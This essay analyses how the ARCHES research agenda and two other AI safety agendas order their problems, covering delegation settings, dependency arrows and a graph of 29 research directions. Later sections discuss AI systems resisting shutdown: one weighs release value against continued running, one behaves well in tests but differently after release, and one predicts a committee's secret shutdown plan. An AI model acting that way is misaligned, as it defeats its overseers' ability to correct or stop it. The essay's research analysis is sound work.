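The priority scores in the appendix do not account for these dependencies. Adversarial robustness gets two dots for importance, two for tractability and only one for neglectedness, because it was already among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Hendrycks and colleagues do not add up the dots, but its total of five would be the lowest of the twelve, while anomaly detection and cybersecurity would lead with eight each. The low score may usefully steer newcomers toward less crowded fields,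 though Hendrycks and colleagues note that robustness to unforeseen adversaries was still fairly neglected. But a funder who used the totals to decide what to fund first would put adversarial robustness last, even though parts of three other categories depend on it.

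## How ARCHES arranges its research directions and what its arrows mean

Hendrycks and colleagues left readers to infer from scattered remarks how their problems depend on one another. A year earlier, Critch and Krueger had shown such dependencies in a series of diagrams in ARCHES. ARCHES is about delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. It sorts its 29 research directions by how many people and AI systems take part in the delegation, and by which human ability the research would strengthen.

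### Twelve cells

The name of each of the four settings gives the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one person hands a task to one AI system. Single/multi means one person and several systems, multi/single means several people sharing one system, and multi/multi means several of each. An institution counts as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. AI systems count as separate if each exchanges far more information internally than with the others.

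Each setting calls for three abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction is conveying what it should do, and control is keeping or regaining command of the situation, especially when the other two fail. Critch and Krueger compare these to what a chief executive, Alice, needs when she delegates work to an employee, Bob. She has to know what Bob can do, explain what she wants, and be able to revoke his building access if he starts to behave erratically.

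Four settings and three abilities give twelve cells, which hold very different numbers of research directions:

| Setting | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

Only nine of the 29 directions are in settings with more than one human stakeholder. Critch and Krueger chose the directions partly to cover a diverse range of AI research, so the low count doesn't mean that those settings need less work.

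### Twenty arrows

Across settings, the arrows between cells run from single/single to both single/multi and multi/single, and from each of those to multi/multi. Within each setting, they run from comprehension to instruction to control.

Combining the two patterns gives 20 arrows between neighbouring cells. Six go from one human stakeholder to several, six go from one AI system to several, and eight go from one ability to the next. To see which cells are upstream of which, give each cell three numbers:

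- 0 for one human stakeholder or 1 for several;
- 0 for one AI system or 1 for several;
- 0 for comprehension, 1 for instruction or 2 for control.

Single/single comprehension is then (0, 0, 0) and multi/multi control is (1, 1, 2). One cell is upstream of another if at least one of its numbers is smaller and none is larger. This rule orders 42 of the 66 pairs of cells and leaves the other 24 unordered. For example, there is no path between single/single control (0, 0, 2) and multi/multi comprehension (1, 1, 0), so the grid doesn't show whether a better off-switch for one system would help outsiders understand another company's systems.

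The 20 arrows put 248 of the 406 pairs of individual directions in order. But an arrow between two cells is a generalisation about the directions in them. Critch and Krueger say only that the grid "summarizes the bulk" of the effects they expect between directions, and at least one pair fits badly. One direction in multi/single comprehension would keep a committee's discussions private from the AI system it oversees. A direction in the next cell, multi/single instruction, would have the system model those discussions. Judging by the grid, the first should help the second, but ARCHES calls their aims "directly contrary".

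### What an arrow claims

Critch and Krueger call the relation between cells "discovery flow-through", which means that progress in one research area benefits another. The word "benefit" in their phrase "benefit but not subsume" shows that the arrows represent helpful inputs.

"Not subsume" means that success in an earlier cell leaves work to do in the later one. This also applies across settings. A person who can instruct each of ten systems separately may still be unable to instruct them all together, because the systems may interfere with one another's work. The claim is weakest for multi/single comprehension. A method that helps one person understand a system will usually help a committee understand it, and Critch and Krueger identify only one direction in that cell, the one on private discussions.

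The definition of control is also evidence against reading the arrows as strict prerequisites. Control matters most when people cannot understand or instruct a system, so an off-switch that worked only for people who understood the system would fail when they most needed it. Comprehension can still be a helpful input to control, because it can help engineers design the switch beforehand.

Helpful inputs also differ from strict prerequisites in that they do not always carry over along a path. If C requires B and B requires A, then C requires A. But if A only helps with B, it may help with a part of B that is irrelevant to C. Of the 42 ordered pairs of cells, 22 are linked only through other cells, and the grid is less reliable evidence about these pairs than about neighbouring cells.

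In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch gave an example of a longer path. Research that makes a single system more transparent could help one person instruct a hierarchy of machines, and that could help many people keep control of many machines. He added that the same path could end badly if powerful institutions understood their own systems well enough to deploy large numbers of them. The institutions might race one another and cause harm through interactions that none of them understood.

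### A prerequisite for safe use

In the chapter on single/single delegation, Critch and Krueger use a stronger word than "benefit". They write that the alignment problem, which they describe as building one AI system that robustly serves one person's goals, "may be viewed as the first and simplest prerequisite" for safely integrating highly intelligent systems into society. If nobody solves it, they think more complex interactions are "highly unlikely to pan out well".

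The later passage is consistent with the diagrams, whose arrows connect areas of research. In that passage, the safe use of AI in society depends on alignment, because people need systems that serve one user reliably before they can safely fill an economy with them. Researchers can still study committees or groups of AI systems while alignment remains unsolved.

The difference has a large effect on when research starts. If all the arrows in the grid were strict prerequisites, the usual procedure for ordering the work would produce five rounds, beginning with single/single comprehension and ending with multi/multi control. If each round took three years, nobody would begin work on multi/multi control for twelve years.

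Critch favours a very different schedule. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he argued that researchers should hurry to work out the problems of multiple stakeholders before others finish solving single/single alignment. A company can't sell a powerful system that won't do what its customers want, so solving single/single alignment also makes powerful systems ready to sell. Many people will then be using many such systems, and the time to prepare will have run out. Critch compared this to alignment researchers' earlier fear that AI would become powerful before anyone knew how to align it.

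Critch also gave the case for starting with single/single delegation. Society's use of AI will consist of many single acts of delegation, so researchers should study those first, just as someone who plans to build a house out of clay should first study clay. He called this position reasonable but did not hold it himself. Both sides can accept that single/single research helps later research, but they disagree about how much time will pass between a solution to single/single alignment and its widespread use. Researchers can study single/single delegation first if that gap is long, but otherwise they have to plan for society's wider use of AI at the same time.

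### Where each direction is filed

Many directions would be useful in more than one cell. Critch and Krueger discuss each of these under "the earliest relevant subsection" and leave readers to infer its later uses from the structure. This avoids repetition, but a direction's place in the grid then shows where it first becomes useful, which may not be where it matters most.

Single/single comprehension is upstream of all eleven other cells. The grid doesn't show whether a direction filed there might help in all twelve cells or only in its own. Critch and Krueger supply some of this information in their entries for individual directions, many of which name other directions that would benefit.

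The rule can also put a direction where few readers would look for it. One direction is the study of how decision-makers behave when they can partly or fully read one another's reasoning, as programs can if they have access to each other's source code. This matters for bargaining among many AI systems, but Critch and Krueger suggest starting with the simplest case, in which one person deals with one fairly transparent system. They therefore file it under single/single control rather than in the multi/multi row.

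The rule also lowers the counts in later cells, because each direction goes in the earliest cell where it is useful. The four directions listed under multi/multi delegation are only those that first become relevant there. Other research may help with multi/multi delegation just as much.

The rule does not always determine where a technique belongs. A technique might help one person instruct many systems and help many people instruct one system, but not help one person instruct one system. It then belongs in both single/multi instruction and multi/single instruction, and neither cell is upstream of the other. If an author has to choose one cell, readers who look only in the other will not find the technique.

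### The empty cell

Single/multi control is the only cell without a research direction. Critch and Krueger describe several problems that belong there but say that they have not identified any actionable research. One problem is what it means to shut down an AI system that can first send a copy of its source code to another system. Two others arise even if each system has a shutdown procedure that is safe when used alone:

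- Shutting down every system at once may be dangerous. A hospital can cope if one doctor takes a day off sick, but not if all of them do.
- Some systems may keep running after the others stop. A pilot can normally take off safely, but not while air traffic controllers around the world are on strike.

The closest existing work Critch and Krueger found was on computer networks, where engineers have ways to shut down a faulty machine or put an idle one to sleep. These methods seem to rely on machines that follow fixed rules, whereas AI systems may learn their own. Much of the work also appears only in patents, which are detailed enough to settle ownership disputes but teach other researchers little. Critch and Krueger therefore see room for academic progress, and leave readers to find concrete next steps.

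A list of the 29 directions would not show this gap, because a list has no place for an item that nobody has thought of. The grid shows it because of its two axes more than its arrows, since a table of settings and abilities without arrows would have the same empty cell.

No research direction begins in the single/multi control cell, but judging by the arrows, a good deal of research should help with its problems. Five cells are upstream of it, and together they hold 20 of the 29 directions. Critch and Krueger say that three of the directions in single/single control have counterparts for several systems: safe shutdown and handoff, corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown), and deference to human decisions.

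The empty cell's only outgoing arrow leads to multi/multi control. If that arrow marked a strict prerequisite, nobody could solve the problems in multi/multi control until somebody solved those in the empty cell. Yet Critch and Krueger describe two directions in multi/multi control and suggest ways to start on both. The first is to stop individual stakeholders from modifying AI systems in ways that would endanger everyone else. The second is to find stable arrangements between people and AI systems in which there is little reason to replace the people. Being able to start on a problem doesn't prove that it can be solved, but their treatment of the two cells fits reading the arrow as a helpful input better than as a strict prerequisite.

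### When deployment gets ahead of research

The last diagram of the series shows how a discovery that helps research can still cause harm. Critch and Krueger imagine a breakthrough in single/single delegation while multi/multi delegation is still poorly understood. Developers use the breakthrough to release several AI systems, each for a different stakeholder. These systems immediately affect one another and one another's users, which their designers have not planned for. If the systems are powerful enough together, the resulting errors could threaten people's safety.

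This chain of events depends on powerful systems multiplying soon after somebody learns to use one well. Critch and Krueger call this the "multiplicity thesis" and argue for it by pointing to incentives. Outsiders will want a share of control over a powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will want to reproduce what the system can do.

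As with the engine and the brakes, the scenario contains a research dependency and a deployment dependency that run in opposite directions:

- Research on single/single delegation helps research on multi/multi delegation.
- The safe release of powerful single/single systems depends on an understanding of multi/multi delegation.

The two are compatible if single/single research informs multi/multi research and developers release powerful systems only when both have gone far enough.

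The second dependency is weaker if people could manage the interactions without new technical research. As grounds for optimism, Critch and Krueger note that countries agreed in 1987 to ban the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger, and that a loosely organised community of engineers has governed the internet's basic protocols. As grounds for pessimism, they note that competing trading algorithms contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and that military leaders entered the First World War with tactics that had not been adapted to the machine gun.

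The ozone case shows that countries can coordinate when they have years to act after discovering a danger. It is much weaker evidence about systems that might interact too fast for people to intervene, as the trading algorithms did. Critch and Krueger make a value judgement that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation before society needs the answers, but they do not predict which side will prove right. They argue that societies usually learn from premature releases, but that nobody could learn from one that caused human extinction.

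In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch opposed stopping single/single research in response to this warning, even though every advance might bring an unsafe release closer. He had met researchers who avoided useful topics for fear of accidentally helping to destroy the world, and he thought this mostly made them unproductive. He preferred that they continue their research with the risks in mind while institutions get better at deciding which systems to deploy. This leaves much of the responsibility to those institutions, because researchers cannot tell from the diagram when multi/multi research has gone far enough.

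### A view of the field, and the agendas before it

Critch and Krueger call the chapters containing their directions a "very coarse description of a very long-term research agenda". Critch was more reluctant to use the word "agenda" when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute, and called the work "a view rather than a plan". He said a plan should also consider which problems are neglected and which ones industry will solve for its own reasons. His own plan would include only some of the directions and focus on settings with several people or several AI systems. On his web page for *ARCHES*, he calls the paper "very far from an authoritative or final statement".

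The grid therefore doesn't show what a funder should pay for first. Work in an upstream cell may benefit many other cells and still be a poor choice for a grant, because companies would do it anyway. Critch expects commercial pressure to solve much of single/single alignment, the most upstream part of the grid. Later that year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) assessed established research areas by how much they might help reduce existential risk.

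Critch and Krueger also compare their work with five earlier agendas, which do not include Ortega and Maini's three categories. They find that none of the five discusses existential risk directly, and that four do not directly address AI systems with multiple stakeholders. The fifth, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and colleagues, 2015), touches on the subject in its section on law and ethics.

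Much of the earlier work belongs in the single/single row. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor and colleagues, 2016) has a similar focus to that row as a whole. *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) corresponds closely to one direction in the row, preference learning, in which a system infers what people want and acts on it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) matches less neatly. It groups five problems by their source: a wrong objective, an objective that takes too much effort to check often, or harmful behaviour while a system learns. The second source creates the problem of supervising a system with limited human feedback. This problem reappears in the single/multi row, where Critch and Krueger propose hierarchies of AI systems that report to one another and to people.

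These comparisons show which parts of the grid earlier agendas covered, but Critch and Krueger do not extend their arrows to those agendas. A reader can learn that reward modelling corresponds to preference learning, but not which of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would have to be solved before reward modelling could work.

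## Building a graph of the 29 ARCHES directions from the text

The grid connects whole cells, so somebody working on preference learning can see that research on comprehension should help, but not which research. Critch and Krueger also name links in their entries for individual directions. Collecting those links produces a graph of 29 problems instead of twelve cells.

### A rule for counting arrows

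Most of the links are in two kinds of passage. Nine entries have a passage headed "Instrumental motivation", in which Critch and Krueger list other directions that would benefit from the work. Every entry has a passage on "Actionability", which suggests how to begin and sometimes names directions whose results would help. A link from A to B could therefore appear in A's entry, B's entry or both.

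The count below uses three rules:

- An arrow runs from A to B if the "Instrumental motivation" passage for A lists B.
- An arrow also runs from A to B if the "Actionability" passage for B names A as a source of help.
- Each arrow counts once, and links that appear only in other passages do not count.

The "Instrumental motivation" passages give 34 arrows, and the "Actionability" passages add 19 more, for a total of 53. Directions 26 to 29 have no "Instrumental motivation" passage and add no outgoing arrows.

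| Direction | Cell | Helps, according to its own entry | Also helps, according to the other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and explainability | Single/single comprehension | – | 14, 16, 19, 21, 25 |
| 2. Calibrated confidence reports | Single/single comprehension | 10, 11, 17 | – |
| 3. Formal verification | Single/single comprehension | – | – |
| 4. AI-assisted deliberation | Single/single comprehension | 6, 17, 23 | – |
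| 5. Models of bounded rationality | Single/single comprehension | 6, 8, 17, 26, 28, 29 | – |
| 6. Preference learning | Single/single instruction | – | 19 |
| 7. Human belief inference | Single/single instruction | 4, 6, 11, 24 | 3 |
| 8. Human cognitive models | Single/single instruction | 4, 6, 11, 24 | 3, 22 |
| 9. Shutdown and handoff methods | Single/single control | – | – |
| 10. Corrigibility | Single/single control | – | – |
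| 11. Deference to humans | Single/single control | 10, 17, 29 | 19 |
| 12. Models of open-source equilibria | Single/single control | 17, 29 | – |
| 13. Rigorous coordination models | Single/multi comprehension | – | 3, 19, 22 |
| 14. Interpretable machine language | Single/multi comprehension | – | 16 |
| 15. Relationship taxonomy and detection | Single/multi comprehension | – | – |
| 16. Interpretable hierarchical reporting | Single/multi comprehension | – | 17 |
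| 17. Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning | Single/multi instruction | – | – |
| 18. Purpose inheritance | Single/multi instruction | – | – |
| 19. Human-compatible ethics learning | Single/multi instruction | 6, 24, 28 | – |
| 20. Self-indication uncertainty | Single/multi instruction | 10, 11, 12, 17, 28, 29 | 19 |
| 21. Privacy for operating committees | Multi/single comprehension | – | – |
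| 22. Modelling committee deliberation | Multi/single instruction | – | – |
| 23. Moderating belief disagreements | Multi/single instruction | – | 25 |
| 24. Resolving planning disagreements | Multi/single instruction | – | 19, 25 |
| 25. Shareable execution control | Multi/single control | – | – |
| 26. Capacity oversight criteria | Multi/multi comprehension | – | – |
| 27. Social contract learning | Multi/multi instruction | – | – |
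| 28. Reimplementation security | Multi/multi control | – | – |
| 29. Human-compatible equilibria | Multi/multi control | – | – |

A looser rule would produce more arrows. For example, the introduction to Direction 12 says that how well people can follow a machine's "thought processes" will probably depend on transparency research, which suggests an arrow from 1 to 12. A motivating scenario for Direction 28, which aims to stop people from altering AI systems in dangerous ways, refers readers to Direction 26 about who should have access to powerful hardware. Two people who read the whole text for links could easily count different numbers of arrows.

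The 53 arrows are also probably only some of the links Critch and Krueger had in mind. Only two arrows are listed in the entries for both directions they connect: AI-assisted deliberation helps to moderate belief disagreements (4 → 23), and self-indication uncertainty helps with corrigibility (20 → 10). They may have wanted to avoid repetition, but a reader who checks only one direction's entry will miss most of the arrows to or from that direction.

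### Agreement with the grid

An arrow follows the grid if it leads from an upstream cell to a downstream one. The last column below shows roughly how many of the 53 arrows would fall into each group if somebody placed them at random among the 812 possible arrows.

| Relation to the grid | "Instrumental motivation" | Added by "Actionability" | Total | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it | 21 | 11 | 32 | 16 |
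| Stays inside one cell | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Joins cells that the grid leaves unordered | 6 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Runs against it | 3 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

The arrows follow the grid about twice as often as chance would predict, and run against it much less often. This is weaker support for the grid than it looks, because Critch and Krueger put each direction in the earliest cell where it is relevant, so its other uses will tend to be in later cells whichever directions it helps.

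Half of the 32 arrows that follow the grid connect neighbouring cells. The other half connect cells that the grid links only indirectly, and the grid is less reliable for these longer links. The entries sometimes give a direct reason for them. For example, an arrow runs from direction 5, in the grid's first cell, to direction 29, in its last, because if researchers could predict what AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, people could limit that power enough to keep control while still benefiting from the systems.

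Five of the six arrows that run against the grid lead into single/single comprehension, the cell upstream of all the others. Comprehension in ARCHES means that people understand machines. Belief inference (Direction 7) and cognitive models (Direction 8) help machines understand people, so Critch and Krueger put them under instruction. But a machine that helps somebody think through a decision may need a model of what that person believes and overlooks, so both directions help AI-assisted deliberation (Direction 4). They also help formal verification (Direction 3), as do coordination models (Direction 13), because nobody can prove that a system is safe for society without a precise description of what that safety means.

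The sixth arrow runs from ethics learning to preference learning (19 → 6). The aim of ethics learning is to find basic principles, such as loyalty or reciprocity, from which an AI system could work out how to behave towards people. A system might use such a principle to decide how much weight to give the preferences of its buyer, its engineers and the public. That decision involves several people, but preference learning is in a single/single cell. Splitting Direction 6 into learning one person's preferences and deciding whose preferences count would remove the conflict with the grid.

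### Links that the entries leave out

Four directions have no arrows: shutdown and handoff methods (9), relationship taxonomy (15), purpose inheritance (18) and social contract learning (27). For at least two of them, the lack of arrows does not mean that the direction is independent of the others.

Corrigibility depends on shutdown methods when a system is deployed. Critch and Krueger explain that a corrigible system won't resist being shut down when safe procedures are "already designed and ready to execute". If a corrigible system flying an aircraft stops when told to, and nobody has worked out how to hand over the controls, everyone on board could die. Researchers can study corrigibility without a general theory of handoff, but anyone deploying the system needs a handoff that works, so 9 → 10 is a deployment dependency.

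Purpose inheritance has a less obvious link to bounded rationality. It is the problem of ensuring that when one AI system creates others, they keep serving the original's purpose. One difficulty is how a system can reason about successors at least as capable as itself. As a partial answer, Critch and Krueger cite work by Garrabrant and colleagues on "logical inductors", which model a reasoner with limited computing power. They discuss the same work at greater length under bounded rationality and suggest improving it, for instance by finding out how much computation the reasoner needs for various tasks. Such improvements could well help with purpose inheritance, but neither entry mentions the other.

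Preference learning has only one outgoing arrow, which seems too few. One suggested way to resolve planning disagreements is to weight a system's models of what different people want, and the system needs those models first. In a comment on Critch's later list of research areas, a reader named Nisan gave a similar example. To build an agent that helps two people draw up a contract within a policy written by a third, developers may first need to know how to build one that does what a single person wants. Critch and Krueger had less reason to name this link because the grid already puts single/single instruction upstream of multi/single instruction. The fullest graph therefore combines the grid with the named arrows.

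### The directions with the most arrows

Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning (Direction 17) receives seven arrows, more than any other direction. It would arrange AI systems in a hierarchy, much like a company, in which a system asks the level above when it is unsure what to do. People could answer only at the top or take part at most levels. Each of the seven directions would help with a different part of this plan:

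- Calibrated confidence reports (2) would help a system recognise when it should ask.
- AI-assisted deliberation (4) would help people give better answers.
- Models of bounded rationality (5) would help developers judge whether an overseer is capable enough to catch a system looking for loopholes.
- Deference to humans (11) would make systems more useful as links in a chain of command.
- Models of open-source equilibria (12) would show what to expect when an overseer can read the source code of the systems below it.
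- Interpretable hierarchical reporting (16) would help engineers understand the hierarchy as a whole.
- Self-indication uncertainty (20) would help a system consider what happens if all its copies make the same decision.

Hierarchical reporting is also a deployment dependency for this direction. Critch and Krueger warn that the hierarchy might make AI systems more capable without reducing existential risk if people can't follow what its systems are doing. An engineer could build the hierarchy first and improve the reports later, but putting the hierarchy in charge of anything important before then would be risky.

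Ethics learning comes next with six incoming arrows, followed by preference learning with five. Self-indication uncertainty has the most outgoing arrows, with seven. Bounded rationality and human cognitive models have six each, and transparency and belief inference have five each.

These rankings depend heavily on which passages count. If only the "Instrumental motivation" passages counted, ethics learning would have no incoming arrows. Transparency would have no outgoing arrows, and so would seem useless to the other 28 directions, only because its entry has no such passage. The number of arrows also doesn't measure how much one direction helps another, so a funder should not treat the count as a score.

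### Directions with only instrumental value

For most directions, Critch and Krueger describe a scenario in which the work could directly reduce the risk of extinction. For five of them, they justify the work only by its benefits to other directions:

- models of bounded rationality (5), which predict what people or machines can work out with limited time and computing power;
- human belief inference (7), in which a system infers what people think is true;
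- human cognitive models (8), which describe features such as attention and memory;
- deference to humans (11), in which a system leaves certain decisions to people even if it thinks it knows better;
- self-indication uncertainty (20), in which a system is unsure which copy of itself it is, or whether it is in a test.

These five directions supply 23 of the 34 arrows in the "Instrumental motivation" passages and 28 of the 53 arrows overall. Someone who judged each direction by its direct effect on extinction risk would find no stated reason to fund any of these five.

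The case for belief inference shows how such indirect value arises. Critch and Krueger describe preference learning as solving an equation,

B(p) = b

where *b* is a person's observed behaviour, *p* is the person's preferences, and B is the process that turns preferences into behaviour. That process also depends on what the person believes, notices and remembers. Suppose that a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. A system that assumes the doctor knows about the allergy might conclude that the doctor wants to harm the patient. A system that infers that the doctor does not know will ask about the allergy instead. Both systems observe the same *b* but reach different conclusions about *p*.

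Belief inference is not a strict prerequisite for preference learning, although preference learning requires some assumption about beliefs. Critch and Krueger describe methods that estimate a person's beliefs and preferences together, which Reddy and colleagues explored in a study with 12 participants. A more elaborate model of the person can also make the result worse. In experiments by Milli and Dragan that Critch and Krueger cite, robots that took people's actions literally were more robust than robots that assumed people were trying to teach them, even when people really were trying to.

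When a list scores each research area separately, supporting work can get a low score or no score of its own. Critch rates ten areas out of 10 for their helpfulness to existential safety, and none of the five directions has its own row. Bounded rationality falls under "agent foundations", the study of what agents are and how they decide, which scores only 3 for helpfulness. Agent foundations also scores 8 for educational value, the highest of the ten, because Critch thinks it is the best area for questioning faulty assumptions about safety.

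In the explanation beside the helpfulness score, Critch expects applications of agent foundations to interpretability, fairness, group decision-making and accountability to be good on balance, but is less sure about applications that speed up AI capabilities in general. A graph could show these uses as separate arrows instead of averaging them into a single score.

An arrow is worth little if it leads to a problem not worth solving. Preference learning has five incoming arrows, but Critch gives it only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. He expects companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements. A funder who agrees should give belief inference less credit for helping preference learning, but could still value its help with deference or formal verification.

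Others thought this score was too low. In the comments on Critch's list, Rohin Shah argued that work very close to preference learning would help developers meet public demands, such as fairness in AI systems, because developers have to turn those vague demands into a training signal. If Shah is right, the five arrows into preference learning are worth considerably more. The graph shows which other directions become more or less valuable depending on who is right, but it does not settle the disagreement.

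### Two cycles around ethics learning

The 34 arrows from the "Instrumental motivation" passages contain no cycle. If they were all strict prerequisites, the directions could be worked through in four rounds. Seventeen could start at once, including self-indication uncertainty, even though it is in a single/multi cell. Preference learning would come in the last round, two rounds after reimplementation security, which is in the grid's final cell. This order is very different from the one the grid would give if its own arrows were strict.

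The "Actionability" passages add arrows that close two cycles:

- Ethics learning helps preference learning, which helps ethics learning (19 → 6 → 19).
- Ethics learning helps to resolve planning disagreements, and work on those disagreements helps ethics learning (19 → 24 → 19).

If all 53 arrows were strict, the procedure would place 24 directions and then stop, because two small cycles would block the other five. Preference learning, ethics learning and planning disagreements would each depend on another member of a cycle. Shareable execution control, which would let several stakeholders each control part of a system's operation, would depend on planning disagreements, and reimplementation security would depend on ethics learning.

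A proposal by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in another comment on Critch's list, helps explain why the real cycles don't have this effect. It treats the cost of further progress in one area as a function of the progress already made in all areas. In these terms, a helpful input lowers the cost of the next step, while a strict prerequisite makes that cost infinite until somebody reaches a certain milestone in the other area.

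In a cycle of helpful inputs, work can start on any problem without waiting for the others, and switching between problems can save time. Suppose that preference learning and ethics learning each have two stages. A stage takes 10 months, or 6 if somebody has already finished a stage of the other problem. Two teams that never shared results would need 40 months of work in total. A single team would need 32 months if it finished preference learning first (10 + 10 + 6 + 6), or 28 if it alternated between the problems (10 + 6 + 6 + 6).

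The wording supports reading these arrows as helpful inputs. Critch and Krueger say only that "implicit progress and insights might also be drawn" from preference learning and planning disagreements. They also describe ethics learning as complementary to preference learning, so that partial progress on each could be combined. For example, a team that can already learn a few simple preferences could use them to test a proposed principle of loyalty, then use that principle to decide whose preferences to learn next.

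### Directions that work against each other

Some directions work against others, and neither a list nor an ordinary dependency graph can show this. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the motivations for some directions may be "directly at odds" with those for others. They say that, at best, this conflict suggests spreading effort across several approaches, but some approaches may have to be cut short.

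The clearest conflict is one ARCHES identifies between keeping a committee's discussions private from an AI system (21) and having the system model those discussions (22). Privacy lets a member who suspects a fault propose a shutdown without giving the system time to prepare. Modelling lets the system fill in details the committee left out of its instructions, but a system good enough at this might also predict a secret proposal to shut it down.

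Critch and Krueger suggest ways to limit the damage. For Direction 21, they borrow from fairness research, which has developed methods to stop a system's decisions from depending on information such as a person's race. A similar constraint could make a system ignore the committee's private discussions even if it learned about them. For Direction 22, they suggest that modelling how a committee accepts and rejects risks may be simpler than modelling its deliberations in general. A system could perhaps learn that narrower pattern from the committee's announced decisions and ignore anything that leaks from its meetings. This would not fully solve the problem, because a good model of how the committee judges risk might still predict when it will want a shutdown.

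Research on human cognitive models can both help and hinder formal verification. Verification may need these models to define what counts as safe for society (8 → 3). But if researchers publish detailed models, developers can tune their systems to pass any safety test based on them. Critch and Krueger suggest that an independent testing institution could keep some models private. The conflict therefore comes from publishing the models rather than developing them, which matters to a funder who requires grant holders to publish everything.

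There are two more conflicts in the passages on side effects:

- Reimplementation security (28) makes AI systems hard to modify. If a system that resists correction used the same techniques, people might be unable to repair it, which would defeat the purpose of corrigibility (10).
- Help with planning disagreements (24) lets people agree on a plan while they still disagree about the facts. They may then have less reason to find out who is right, which is part of the purpose of moderating belief disagreements (23).

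Neither conflict is a reason to avoid the work. For example, developers could make a system hard for outsiders to modify while keeping a protected way for authorised people to repair it. But a funder who supported only reimplementation security couldn't be sure that anyone was working on the means of repair.

### A possible strict prerequisite

Most arrows in the graph represent helpful inputs, but 20 → 10 may be a strict prerequisite. Critch and Krueger call it "an open question" whether self-indication uncertainty, implicit or explicit, is necessary for corrigibility.

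Their argument starts with a system that has been released but is not sure that it has left the laboratory. It receives a command to shut down. If this is a test, refusing could mean that its developers never release it, and it would lose the chance to pursue its goal in the real world. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to being in a test, D the value to its goal of being released after passing, and R the value of continuing to run if it is already in the real world. If refusal in a test and shutdown in the real world are both worth nothing to it, the system does better by obeying when

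*q* × D > (1 − *q*) × R

If D and R are equal, the system obeys only when it thinks a test is more likely than not. If it puts the chance of a test at 1%, release would have to be worth more than 99 times as much as continuing to run. The uncertainty provides little protection once the system is nearly sure it is in the real world.

This also conflicts with safety testing. A system that can ask whether it is in a test may learn to tell, and Critch and Krueger warn that it could then behave well in tests and differently after release. Developers who rely on self-indication uncertainty need the system to keep asking without ever becoming confident of the answer, which may be difficult with a highly capable system.

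Researchers have tried other ways to make systems corrigible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a system uncertain about its reward function, so that it treated a person's attempt to shut it down as evidence that shutting down would serve its goal. Critch and Krueger do not consider this a full solution. Carey showed that the system may still resist shutdown if its designers specify the uncertainty badly, and Milli and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a system perform worse. Others have tried changing a system's beliefs or rewards to give it less reason to resist.

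If any of these methods eventually works without self-indication uncertainty, 20 → 10 does not mark a strict prerequisite. But the word "implicit" makes this hard to establish. Even if a system reliably accepted correction without explicitly representing whether it was in a test, its developers might be unable to tell whether it had learned to act as though it could be in one.

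## Placing the same problems in all three documents

The three documents share many problems but often put them under different headings, which changes the apparent purpose of solving them. The table shows where each document places six of these problems, along with any work listed as helping with them. Ortega and Maini name no such work, so their column gives only a category. Numbers refer to the ARCHES directions.

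| Problem | Ortega and Maini, 2018 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Critch and Krueger, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Assurance (monitoring) | No heading; parts of three monitoring problems | Comprehension (1, 14, 16); 1 helps the other two |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Robustness | Monitoring; no help named | Comprehension (2); no help named |
| Preference learning | Specification | Alignment, as value learning; learned objectives need adversarial robustness | Instruction (6); helped by 4, 5, 7, 8 and 19 |
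| Interruption and corrigibility | Assurance (enforcement) | No heading; calibration and anomaly detection show people when to step in | Control (9, 10, 11); 10 and 11 helped by 2 and 20, among others |
| Adversarial robustness | Robustness | Robustness; anomaly detection and low confidence scores may help | No direction |
| Coordination among systems or stakeholders | Absent | A possible future topic in systemic safety | 13 to 29; helped by most single/single work |

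None of the three documents has a place for all six problems. Ortega and Maini leave out coordination, Critch and Krueger have no direction on adversarial robustness, and only three of the six have their own heading in the 2021 list.

Six problems have 30 possible arrows between them. Ortega and Maini state none of these, and Hendrycks and colleagues state about three: calibration helps people decide when to override a system, low confidence scores may help against adversarial inputs, and adversarial robustness protects learned objectives. The entries in ARCHES give seven, four of which lead to coordination. Only the arrow from calibration to interruption appears in both ARCHES and the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. The two rarely conflict about a dependency, mainly because they discuss different pairs of problems.

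### Interpretability as a tool and as a foundation

In the 2018 post, interpretability helps people monitor a system. The 2021 list also treats it as part of monitoring, but divides it among three problems, none of which has "interpretability" in its heading. Under anomaly detection, Hendrycks and colleagues want explanations of how an anomaly arose. Under honest outputs, they want models to explain themselves faithfully. Under hidden functions, they want tools for inspecting models, perhaps including a way to predict a model's abilities from its weights alone.

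Critch and Krueger make it their first direction, under the name "transparency and explainability". They want developers to understand a system well enough to judge whether it is safe before they release it, and suggest that measures of transparency could also guide training. Several later directions draw on this work, sometimes in ways that a reader of the two lists would be unlikely to guess:

- If inspection shows that a system has worked out what its overseers said in private, developers could return it to an earlier state (Direction 21).
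- Several institutions may each have the power to stop a shared system (Direction 25). If they can't tell whether it is working properly, they may stop it so often that it becomes useless.

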